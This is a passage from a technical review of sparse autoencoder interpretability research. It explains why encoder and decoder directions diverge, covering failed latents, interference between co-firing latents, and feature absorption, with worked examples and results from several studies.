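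The cosines of these latents should therefore be close to 0. Nanda left them out of his median, which was 0.5. They were the majority, so including them would have lowered it to nearly 0. Averages from different SAEs are comparable only if failed latents are handled the same way in each.

Anthropic traced the shared encoder direction to a small number of MLP neurons that are weakly active over the whole dataset. The rare latents have almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. The proposed explanation is that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. When such a latent fires, it increases the sparsity penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so training pushes its score down.

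The form of the encoder shows why these pushes would all have the same direction. The SAEs in question subtract the decoder's offset before encoding, so a latent's score is

w·(x − b_dec) + b

A gradient step that lowers this score reduces the bias b and moves w by a small multiple of −(x − b_dec). This change to w differs between inputs for neurons whose activity varies, but it is almost the same every time for neurons with nearly constant activity, so there the changes add up. All failing latents receive the same push on these neurons. The direction of the push depends mainly on the model's activations and not on the SAE's initial weights, which would explain why it recurs across random seeds.

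The weights on these neurons then work as a second negative bias. If 100 such neurons each enter the encoder with a constant value of 0.1, and a latent has a weight of −0.1 on each, together they lower its score by 1 on every input. A low cosine in this group is therefore a sign of a failed latent, whose encoder direction reflects how training switched it off and whose decoder direction never became useful. Anthropic presents this account as a hypothesis in an informal note and asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

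The same mechanism may widen the angle in latents that work. According to Anthropic, almost every other latent puts similar weight on the weakly active neurons, but the frequently firing ones also have large weights elsewhere. In the example, the 100 weights form a vector of length 1, and the decoder direction has no weight on these neurons. If the rest of a latent's encoder direction also has length 1 and is parallel to its decoder direction, the cosine between the full encoder direction and the decoder direction is only 0.71. The extra component only adds a constant to the score, which the bias could have supplied. This is a practical case of an encoder tilting into directions where activations barely vary. Neither Nanda nor Anthropic reports how much this effect lowers the cosine of a typical latent.

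### Why the figures differ between SAE families

The best-controlled comparison is between layers, because the Gemma Scope SAEs that Liu and Deng measured share a model, an activation function and a dictionary size. Their mean cosine is about 0.55 in early layers and about 0.8 on average. The measurements do not show why the layer matters. One possible reason is that early activations vary in fewer directions, which would leave more room for encoder components that have no effect on the score.

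The type of activation may matter too. Among the language-model SAEs with a stated figure, the lowest averages come from Nanda's SAE, which was trained on an MLP layer, and from Gemma Scope's early layers. Gemma Scope's later layers, in the residual stream, have much higher averages. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' finding that tied weights did worse only on MLP activations. But Brzozowski and Chung later found that tying worsened reconstruction on the residual stream. Nanda's SAE also differs from Gemma Scope in model, activation function and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of activation type.

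Many designers start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so initialization may affect the final angle between them. O'Neill and colleagues initialized their SAEs this way, with a cosine of 1, and training lowered the mean cosine to 0.57. That result doesn't show how much the starting point affects the final angle. Testing this would require training otherwise identical SAEs from parallel and from random encoder directions and comparing the final angles. None of the studies in the table reports doing so.

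Initialization has a clearer effect on latents that barely train. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) sets the encoder to the decoder's transpose multiplied by n/m, where n is the number of input dimensions and m the number of latents. Each decoder entry starts as a random number between −1/√n and 1/√n, so a decoder direction has a squared length of about 1/3 and the alignment score starts at about n/(3m). With eight times as many latents as dimensions, this is about 0.04. If the decoder directions instead started with length 1 and the encoder started as their exact transpose, the score would start at 1.

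The cosine is 1 in both cases, so a latent that stopped training immediately would look perfectly aligned by cosine, while its alignment score would be near 0 under one recipe and 1 under the other. A score near 0 can also mean that the encoder vector is short, although Brzozowski and Chung describe the two directions in their low-scoring group as perpendicular. Anthropic also adds a small penalty for latents that do not fire, which the team found extremely helpful in reducing the number of dead latents, so the proportion of failed latents in an average depends on the recipe too. The team did not extensively test its choices one at a time.

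The activation function could also affect the angle, because a JumpReLU threshold reduces the need for the encoder to tilt. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, and its high cosines fit this reasoning. Zhang and Wang benchmarked seven types of SAE, but they report the angles by family, and a family can mix several types, widths and layers. Their range of 24 to 50 degrees therefore shows that the gap is widespread, but we can't use it to identify which design makes the gap larger.

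Width could affect the cosine because a larger dictionary fits more decoder directions into the same space. The Llama Scope SAEs have eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions, compared with about 4.6 times for the Gemma Scope SAEs, and their cosines are lower, which is consistent with an effect of width. But the two families also differ in the underlying model and the activation function, since Llama Scope used TopK. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with between 3,072 and 12,288 latents on the same embeddings, which would have allowed a cleaner test, but they report the mean cosine for only one of them.

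## How do trained encoders handle features that overlap and occur together?

Interference can produce a wide angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions only if latents that fire together have overlapping decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams measured this overlap in SAEs that differed only in how much freedom the encoder had. With tied weights, latents that often fired together ended up with nearly perpendicular decoder directions. With untied weights, many of these pairs kept a positive overlap, and the encoder cancelled the resulting interference.

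### Effective interference

Since an overlap matters only for latents that fire together, Costa and Tolooshams combine it with statistics of the code. For decoder directions of length 1, they define the effective interference between latents i and j as

I_ij = (d_i·d_j) E[z_i z_j]

where E is the average over inputs. The average product E[z_i z_j] equals the fraction of inputs on which both latents fire, multiplied by the mean product of their activations on those inputs. Effective interference is therefore the product of the overlap, how often the pair fires together, and how strongly. Frequent weak interactions can add up to the same value as rare strong ones. With an overlap of 0.6, firing together on 10% of inputs with a mean product of 0.2 gives 0.012, and so does firing together on 0.1% of inputs with a mean product of 20.

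The overlap does not determine the other two factors. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two decoder directions and the similarity of their activation patterns can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs its input exactly. Most overlaps in a large dictionary also have almost no effect, because the latents rarely fire together. With 40 of 16,384 latents active on each token, an average pair fires together on about six tokens in a million.

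Effective interference shows up in the squared length of the reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy:

E‖x̂‖² = Σ E[z_i²] + 2 Σ I_ij

where the second sum counts each pair once. Take the earlier example of two decoder directions with an overlap of 0.6 and strengths of 1 and 2. On their own, the two contributions have squared lengths of 1 and 4, but their sum has a squared length of 7.4. The extra 2.4 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 2. Costa and Tolooshams call positive interference like this constructive. With an overlap of −0.6 the energy would be 2.6, and the interference would be destructive. The words refer only to the sign of the term. Constructive interference does not necessarily make the reconstruction more accurate, because accuracy also depends on how well x̂ lines up with x.

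### The encoder consistency identity

The same substitution works for every SAE whose active latents output their score unchanged, which includes ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An active latent computes z_i = w_i·x + b_i. The activation x is the reconstruction plus a residual r, the part that the SAE misses, so x = Dz + r. (Costa and Tolooshams subtract a fixed offset from the activations beforehand, so there is no b_dec.) Putting this into the encoder gives

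z_i = (w_i·d_i) z_i + Σ (w_i·d_j) z_j + b_i + w_i·r

where the sum runs over the other active latents. Subtracting z_i from both sides gives

0 = (w_i·d_i − 1) z_i + Σ (w_i·d_j) z_j + b_i + w_i·r

Averaging this equation over the inputs on which latent i fires gives the encoder consistency identity. The first term is the *self-response mismatch*, which is zero when the latent's alignment score is 1. The sum is the *incoming cross-talk* from other latents, b_i is the *bias*, and w_i·r is the *residual coupling*, which is how much of the residual the encoder direction picks up.

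The latent from the first worked example shows how the terms balance. It has w = (−0.2, 1.4), b = −0.2 and d = (0.6, 0.8), and for x = (2, 1.5) it contributes (0.9, 1.2). Suppose other latents supply the remaining (1.1, 0.3) exactly. The alignment score is 1, so the self-response mismatch is zero. The residual is zero, so the residual coupling is also zero. The incoming cross-talk is w·(1.1, 0.3) = 0.2, and the bias of −0.2 cancels it.

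The identity is algebraic, so it holds for a badly trained SAE as well as for a good one. It constrains the weights only when the strengths also give the best reconstruction possible with the active latents. The residual is then perpendicular to every active decoder direction (D_Sᵀr = 0), a condition Costa and Tolooshams call code optimality. If a latent's encoder direction is parallel to its decoder direction, its residual coupling is therefore zero. An untied encoder direction can have a component outside the span of the active decoder directions, so it may still pick up some of the residual.

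### Four ways to balance the terms

The most constrained SAE has tied weights of length 1 and no bias. Its self-response mismatch is zero, there is no bias to adjust, and code optimality removes the residual coupling. The cross-talk must therefore be zero as well:

(D_SᵀD_S − I) z_S = 0

With two active latents, this is possible only if their decoder directions are perpendicular. With four or more, positive and negative overlaps can cancel for a particular set of strengths, but not for every set. If the strengths vary enough across inputs that activate the same latents, those latents' decoder directions must all be perpendicular to each other. The condition doesn't apply to latents that never fire together.

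Training pushes the directions the same way. Costa and Tolooshams show that when two latents with overlap ρ are both active, a small gradient step of size η, followed by rescaling the directions to length 1, changes the overlap by about

−2ηρ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²

This always moves the overlap ρ towards zero. In the two-feature example, the tied scores are 2.2 and 2.6, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the overlap from 0.6 to about 0.54. The change happens only on inputs where both latents fire, so pairs that often fire together lose their overlap fastest.

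A learned bias relaxes the constraint, because it can offset a latent's average cross-talk. With tied weights of length 1, the identity then gives

b_i = −Σ (d_i·d_j) E[z_j | i fires]

Alternatively, the encoder direction can stay parallel to the decoder direction but change its length, which Costa and Tolooshams call the encoder gain. With w_i = α_i d_i and no bias, the length that balances the identity is

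α_i = 1 / (1 + C_i / E[z_i | i fires])

where C_i = Σ (d_i·d_j) E[z_j | i fires] is the average cross-talk that the bias would have had to offset. Positive cross-talk calls for an encoder shorter than 1, and negative cross-talk for a longer one.

To compare these options, suppose that feature 1 always has strength 1 when it is present, and that feature 2 occurs with it half the time at strength 2. The mean strength of feature 2 on these inputs is 1, and the overlap is 0.6, so the average cross-talk is 0.6. The formulas give a bias of −0.6 or an encoder length of 1/1.6 = 0.625. The table shows the resulting scores for latent 1.

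| Features present | Correct value | Tied | Tied, bias −0.6 | Tied, length 0.625 | Untied (dual encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.375 | 1 |
| Average of these two rows | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only, at strength 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

The bias and the shorter encoder both correct the average but leave errors on each input. The shorter encoder also scales down the true signal. If feature 1 appeared alone at strength 3, the latent with the shorter encoder would score 1.875, and the latent with the bias would score 2.4. Both latents score higher in the last row, where feature 1 is absent, than when feature 1 is present alone.

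The shortened encoder has an alignment score of 0.625 even though it points in exactly the same direction as the decoder. A score somewhat below 1 can therefore result from positive cross-talk and does not always mean that the latent is defective.

The fourth option is to let a latent's encoder direction differ from its decoder direction. The dual encoder satisfies the identity without a bias. One trained encoder cannot match the dual for every set of active latents, so Costa and Tolooshams predict that it will suppress cross-talk mainly between latents that often fire together strongly, while their decoder directions can still overlap.

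### What the trained SAEs did

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual-stream activations after layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a target of 40 active per token, and training used 200 million tokens. They compared four families: TopK; JumpReLU; BatchTopK, which applies the limit of 40 as an average over a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which has to reconstruct the activation with nested groups of latents as well as with the full set. For each family they trained five encoders, all starting equal to the decoder. Untied encoders had no bias, which isolates the effect of the separate direction but differs from common practice.

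During training, the squared overlaps across the whole dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Overlaps accumulated among latents that rarely interact. In the fully tied SAEs, pairs that fired together often and strongly had overlaps near zero or below, as the first route requires. Some of these pairs had positive overlaps in SAEs with a bias, a free encoder length or an untied encoder. In the untied SAEs, pairs that fired together often and strongly clearly tended towards positive overlap, but the cross-talk w_i·d_j between them stayed concentrated near zero. This is direct evidence that untied encoders tilt to cancel interference.

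The learned biases and encoder lengths closely matched the formulas. For TopK and BatchTopK, the average discrepancy was 0.04–0.05 for the bias and 0.03–0.06 for the length. For Matryoshka and JumpReLU, it was 0.11–0.15. This is a weaker test than it appears, because in SAEs with tied weights and a bias, the gap between the predicted and learned bias always equals the residual coupling. A close match therefore shows that the codes are nearly optimal for their supports, but any trained SAE with such codes would have a bias close to the predicted one.

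Constructive and destructive terms together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction energy in the untied SAEs, and the net contribution was about 15–25%. Random overlaps alone could produce a total that large. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute overlap of about 0.029, so 40 equally strong latents with random directions would produce terms totalling about 110% of the energy, though unequal strengths would lower that figure. The net contribution is better evidence that the SAE's overlaps follow its co-firing patterns, because random overlaps would nearly cancel.

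Interference of this size does not easily account for the widest gaps between encoder and decoder directions, which suggests that other causes contribute to them. If the 40 latents are again equally strong and both ranges are at their midpoints, the absolute overlaps between a typical latent and its 39 partners add up to about 0.56. If a single partner accounted for all of that, the dual encoder's cosine would be 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees. Spreading the overlap over several mutually perpendicular partners would make the angle smaller. Typical gaps in published SAEs range from 24 to 60 degrees. The estimate is rough because a weak latent can overlap heavily with strong ones without adding much energy.

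The reconstruction errors also show that an encoder does not need a direction different from the decoder's to handle most interference. The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each SAE failed to reconstruct.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no bias | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Tied, learned bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
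| Tied direction, learned length | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Tied direction, learned length and bias | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Untied, no bias | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

In every family, adding a bias to the tied SAE gave more than 80% of the improvement from untying. Untying also left more latents that never fired: 17.6% in the JumpReLU SAE and 5–6% in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, compared with less than 1% in all the tied versions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the last rows may not be reliable. An untied encoder with a bias, the usual design, might do better still.

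Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, and in untied SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. These published language-model SAEs generally had more effective interference than Costa and Tolooshams' own untied SAEs. Costa and Tolooshams suggest that longer training and other training details may increase this interference, so the percentages should not be taken as typical of SAEs in general.

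The theory behind the four routes is narrower than the experiments. It takes the set of active latents as given, although cross-talk also affects which latents fire, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The orthogonalization result covers only two latents and one small gradient step. The code-optimality gap shrank during training but did not reach zero, and it can grow on text unlike the training data. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the gap cannot reach zero because the penalty holds each activation below its best value for reconstruction. An SAE with an untied encoder and a bias can use several routes at once, and Costa and Tolooshams do not claim to have identified a single mechanism.

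### Where the positive overlap comes from

An untied SAE can keep positive overlaps, but the experiments don't show why it would. One possibility is that the language model itself gives similar directions to features that occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this in small autoencoders whose true features were known. Each input was a list showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder compressed the list into a much shorter vector and reconstructed it with tied weights:

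f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i)

Here f_i is 1 if word i is present, and the sum over the other words is interference. This interference would be noise if words occurred independently. But when two words tend to occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and a positive overlap adds this evidence to the score.

In the extreme case, two words always appear together. If they share one direction with a squared length of 0.5, each contributes 0.5 to its own score and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed as 1. Two perpendicular directions would also work, but each would need a squared length of 1, which doubles the total squared length. Prieto and colleagues argue more generally that filtering out interference requires a total squared weight of about one per feature, while projecting the data onto m shared dimensions requires a total of only m. Tight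 compression and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favour overlapping directions.

For example, the autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" as nearly zero when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the cases where it appeared. "Christmas" reached only 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" supplied the rest. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of the false signal. The autoencoder could therefore use overlap constructively and filter out interference for the same word.

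In earlier toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there is room, place them side by side when there is less, and merge them into one direction when there is less still. If language models had enough room for perpendicular directions, latents that fire together would barely overlap, and there would be little reason for their encoders to tilt away from their decoders. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the months also became perpendicular as the compressed vector grew longer, but those for Roman numerals stayed clustered at the same vector length. The arrangement depends on how much capacity each group of features gets, and it is unlikely to be uniform across a language model.

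Prieto and colleagues use "constructive" for interference that improves the reconstruction of a feature, while Costa and Tolooshams use it for a positive term in the energy. Prieto and colleagues know the true features and study the directions that a network learns for them, but they consider only tied weights. Costa and Tolooshams study latents, which may not match the language model's features. The positive overlaps they find are consistent with the language model placing related features close together, but they could also come from the SAE.

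*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE's decoder directions can overlap even when the underlying features don't, if the SAE allows too few active latents. In one experiment, the data came from five perpendicular features, with two active on average and one positively correlated with the other four. An SAE that allowed two active latents per input recovered all five features. When it allowed an average of 1.8, the decoder directions for the other four features each absorbed part of the correlated one, even though training started from the correct solution. In a larger example with 50 features and too few active latents, a dictionary that mixed features had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the true features (4.88).

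Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. Costa and Tolooshams found that allowing more latents to fire generally reduced the average absolute overlap between decoder directions, except in the fully tied SAEs. The mixing explanation predicts this result if 40 active latents are too few for Pythia-160M, but the result doesn't establish that explanation, because allowing more active latents also affects how the decoder is trained in other ways.

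A dictionary with too few latents causes a similar problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, a general one and a specific one that could occur only alongside it. The latent learned the general feature plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, this mixing fell sharply as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never disappeared. Two latents that each absorb part of the same missing feature will overlap along that feature's direction.

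Nor does the positive overlap have to come from the limits of the encoder. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the best possible dictionary and codes under an L1 penalty, with no encoder at all. He derived a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two latents considered alone, it limits their overlap to at most

1 − m₂ / E[z₂]

where m₂ is the smallest activation of latent 2 on inputs where latent 1 is off, provided that latent 2 is off on some inputs. If the two are ever off together, m₂ is 0 and any positive overlap passes. If latent 2 is always strongly active whenever latent 1 is off, a positive overlap is unstable, because one latent could take over part of the other's work at a lower penalty. Latents in a sparse SAE are off together on almost every token, so this pairwise condition seldom rules out positive overlap, even when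 the code is as good as it can be.

The mixing that Chanin and colleagues observed changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions almost equally, so it does not by itself make them differ. But if several latents mix in the same missing feature and then fire together, an untied encoder has to tilt away from the decoder to cancel the cross-talk between them. Part of the mismatch in a trained SAE may therefore correct for overlaps that the SAE's own decoder introduced, so the mismatch alone is not evidence that the language model's features overlap.

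## Does a mismatch mean that one latent has absorbed another's feature?

A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is not enough to show absorption. Absorption makes the two directions differ, but latents that correctly track overlapping features can have exactly the same weights as latents with absorption. In a language model, absorption may change the angle between the directions by only a few degrees.

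*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short". A second latent, specific to variants of "short", fires there instead, and its decoder direction contains part of the "starts with S" direction. In this pattern, called feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general feature's direction, and the general latent stops firing on those cases. It differs from feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, another SAE in the paper has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Split latents like these are easy to identify and together still track the letter.

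### How one latent takes over another's feature

Let p be the direction of a general feature, such as starting with S, and c the direction of a specific one, such as being the word "short". The specific feature occurs only when the general one does. Assume that p and c are perpendicular unit vectors and that each feature has strength 1 when present. If we ignore all other features, the activation is either p or p + c whenever the general feature is present.

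The interpretable solution has one latent with both directions equal to p and another with both equal to c. On p + c, both latents fire at 1. The absorbed solution uses these weights instead:

| | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | p − c | √2c |
| Decoder direction | p | (p + c)/√2 |
| Activation on p | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on p + c | 0 | 1.41 |

On p, the reconstruction is 1 × p. On p + c, it is √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c. Both are exact, but on p + c the absorbed solution uses one active latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty is 1.41 instead of 2. The penalty on p is 1 in either solution. Training for sparsity therefore favors the absorbed solution, and the reconstruction loss doesn't prevent it.

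Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the general latent's encoder direction is p − δc and the specific latent's decoder direction points along c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays exact for every δ while the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ increases. They let the specific decoder direction grow longer than 1, so their penalty on p + c falls from 2 to 1. The table gives the results on p + c when all decoder directions have length 1.

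| δ | General latent's activation | Specific latent's activation | L1 cost | Active latents | Cosine of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

An L1 penalty falls with every small step towards absorption, whereas a penalty on the number of active latents falls only at the last step, when the general latent switches off.

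### The same weights without absorption

The absorbed encoder directions are exactly the dual encoder of the absorbed decoder directions. The general encoder direction, p − c, has an inner product of 1 with p and 0 with (p + c)/√2. The specific one, √2c, has an inner product of 0 with p and 1 with (p + c)/√2. The two decoder directions overlap by 0.71, so the formula √(1 − ρ²) gives a cosine of 0.71 between the encoder and decoder directions of each latent. The features p and c do not overlap, so the SAE introduced the overlap between the decoder directions, and its encoder directions tilt to compensate.

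A different language model could really have two overlapping features, with directions p and (p + c)/√2. An SAE that recovered them perfectly would have these decoder directions, and without noise its ideal encoder directions would be p − c and √2c. These weights are the same as in the absorption case, with a cosine of 0.71 and an alignment score of 1, so no calculation on the weights alone can distinguish absorption from genuine overlap.

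Statistics on which latents fire together can help. In the absorbed solution, the two latents never fire on the same input, so their effective interference is zero even though their decoder directions overlap strongly. The tilts that Costa and Tolooshams observed were between latents that often fire together, so absorption does not explain them unless it is partial. But two latents that never fire together may not be a case of absorption, because some features exclude each other.

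A probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, gives stronger evidence because its labels come from outside the SAE. If absorption has occurred, the inputs on which only the specific latent fires still have the general property, so the probe's positive examples include both p and p + c. The best probe direction is then p, the general latent's *decoder* direction. If the features instead overlap and the specific inputs lack the general property, the probe has to accept p and reject (p + c)/√2, which pushes it towards p − c, the general latent's *encoder* direction.

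A third test is to remove the specific latent's contribution from the activation and see whether the language model loses the general information.

### Absorption in toy models

Perpendicular features do not interfere with each other, so a toy model built from them can show whether absorption occurs without interference. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on activations made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always at strength 1. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

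The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The general latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder direction gained a negative component along feature 1, so it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The specific latent kept a clean encoder direction, but its decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The latents for the other two features did not change. A hierarchy between features is therefore enough to cause a mismatch.

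Absorption became partial when the strength of feature 0 varied slightly around 1. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. These values match the family of solutions above at δ = 0.78, or a cosine of 0.79. A specific latent that has absorbed the general direction always writes the two features in the same proportion, so the general latent must fire weakly to correct the mixture. When feature 0 fell to 0.75, the general latent switched off.

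Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is not strict. In another experiment, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. When both features were present, the general latent still fired, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 made it stop firing on those inputs. For small δ, the L1 penalty on inputs with both features falls in proportion to δ, but the squared error on inputs with feature 1 alone grows only as δ². Some absorption therefore lowers the total loss even when the hierarchy has exceptions, and a larger L1 coefficient increases the amount of absorption that does so.

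The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues used twelve perpendicular features, one of which could occur only when another did. On average, each input contained 2.14 features, but the SAE could use only two latents. By representing two features with one latent, the SAE could use the other latent for the rest of the input and improve its reconstruction.

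The team also represented ten features in nine dimensions, so the features' directions overlapped, with cosines of about ±0.1. Absorption still occurred. The general latent's encoder direction tilted away from the specific feature, which kept the latent off when that feature was active, and away from the eight unrelated features, which reduced interference. The cosine between the latent's encoder and decoder directions reflects both effects. Tying the weights removed absorption in the four-feature and ten-feature models but worsened reconstruction in the ten-feature model.

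### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues chose first letters as a property they could check for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream. For each probe, they took the SAE latent with the closest encoder direction and tested how well it detected tokens starting with that letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

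No SAE matched the probes. The errors depended on the SAE's L0, the average number of latents active on a token. With a low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one. With a high L0, they missed few tokens with the right letter but often fired on the wrong one. Absorption would cause missed tokens, but so would a threshold that is too high, so Chanin and colleagues examined individual misses.

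The "starts with S" latent is number 6510 in an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085 does. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

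Removing latent 1085 on the token "short" reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" probe direction from the latent's contribution. The model therefore used the part of the contribution that lies along that direction, which the weights alone could not have shown.

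The low cosine of 0.12 also shows how small a mismatch absorption can leave. In the worked example, both features had strength 1. If the general feature has strength s and the specific one has strength t, the absorbed encoder direction of the general latent is p − (s/t)c, and both latents have a cosine of

1 / √(1 + (s/t)²)

If a specific latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the general direction, then s/t = 0.12 and the encoder-decoder cosine is 0.99, an angle of about 7 degrees. The specific feature is so strong that a slight tilt in the general latent's encoder direction switches that latent off. The absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected mostly had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so absorption by itself would leave the encoder and decoder directions of such latents almost parallel.

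The tilts could add up in the general latent. If it lost a hundred tokens, each to a specific latent in a different perpendicular direction, its cosine would fall to about 0.64, while those of the specific latents would stay near 0.99. This is a rough calculation, and a JumpReLU threshold would reduce the tilt. Absorption could therefore contribute noticeably to the mismatch of a few very general latents, but it is probably a poor explanation for a median angle of 24 to 60 degrees across a whole SAE.

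To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which the probe was correct but none of the main latents for the letter activated. They counted a token as a case of absorption if another latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and removing that latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, at least 1.0 above the next largest. The effect is the change in the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the wrong letters. In the "short" example, it was above 6 for the absorbing latent and well below 0.5 for all others. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

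They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of open SAEs and their own, which they trained with an L1 penalty on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and with TopK on Llama. The rate increased with the number of latents and with sparsity, but showed no clear trend across layers. Using fewer latents or lower sparsity could therefore reduce absorption without eliminating it.

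The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the general direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token, so removing a latent from the original token has little effect.

A later version of the metric, in the SAEBench collection of tests, works at every layer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version measures each latent's contribution to the probe direction instead of running the removal experiment. This takes less compute, but it no longer shows that the model uses the contribution. Neither version uses the encoder-decoder cosine. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry between the two directions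 might help to detect absorption, but they warn that it can have other causes.

### When absorption is the cheaper code

Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries shows that hierarchical pairs of latents are unstable even when there is no encoder. Absorption therefore does not come from the encoder having to compute every activation with one fixed linear step.

The argument uses the condition that limits how much two decoder directions may overlap. Besides a maximum, it sets a minimum overlap of

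1 − M₂ / E[z₂]

where M₂ is the largest activation of latent 2 on inputs where latent 1 is off. Let latent 1 track p and latent 2 track c. Since c never occurs without p, M₂ is 0 and the minimum overlap is 1. The two decoder directions would have to be identical, but p and c are perpendicular, so the interpretable solution is not optimal. In the absorbed solution, latent 2 reaches 1.41 while latent 1 is off. If the specific feature is present on 5% of inputs, E[z₂] is 0.07 and the minimum becomes −19, which every pair of directions satisfies.

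Absorption thus makes the two latents mutually exclusive, and feature splitting does the same by giving each specific case its own latent. In both cases the training objective determines the code, and the SAE produces that code by tilting its encoder directions away from its decoder directions.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, using 3,700 sufficiently active latents. None of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Absorption and splitting would produce the absence of strict hierarchies seen on the training text, but this absence is weak evidence for either, because a pair passes if the specific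 latent fires strongly just once while the general one is off.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a related choice. Their model has a family of specific features, such as apple, banana and pear, with directions v + αrᵢ. The direction v is common to the family (fruit), and each rᵢ is a perpendicular direction unique to one member. When k members are present at once, an SAE can use one latent for each, at a sparsity cost of λk and with no error. Or it can use a single latent for v, which costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper if

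λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two members and 0.625 for five. If only one member is present, the shared latent never lowers the loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the general latent replaces the specific ones, whereas the "short" latent took over from the general one. They distinguish the two kinds and state that their theorem does not predict when a latent will fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. The two kinds also have opposite effects on the weights, because in this model the encoder and decoder directions differ when the features have not been merged. A single latent for v can use v as both its encoder and decoder direction, which gives a cosine of 1. Separate latents for the family members have overlapping decoder directions, and if each encoder responds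 only to the unique part of its member, the cosine is α/√(1 + α²), or 0.58 at α² = 0.5.

In simulation, the threshold was within 15% of the observed transition in all 30 settings, although this check compares the losses of the same two codes that the formula does. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs instead, the transition was within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

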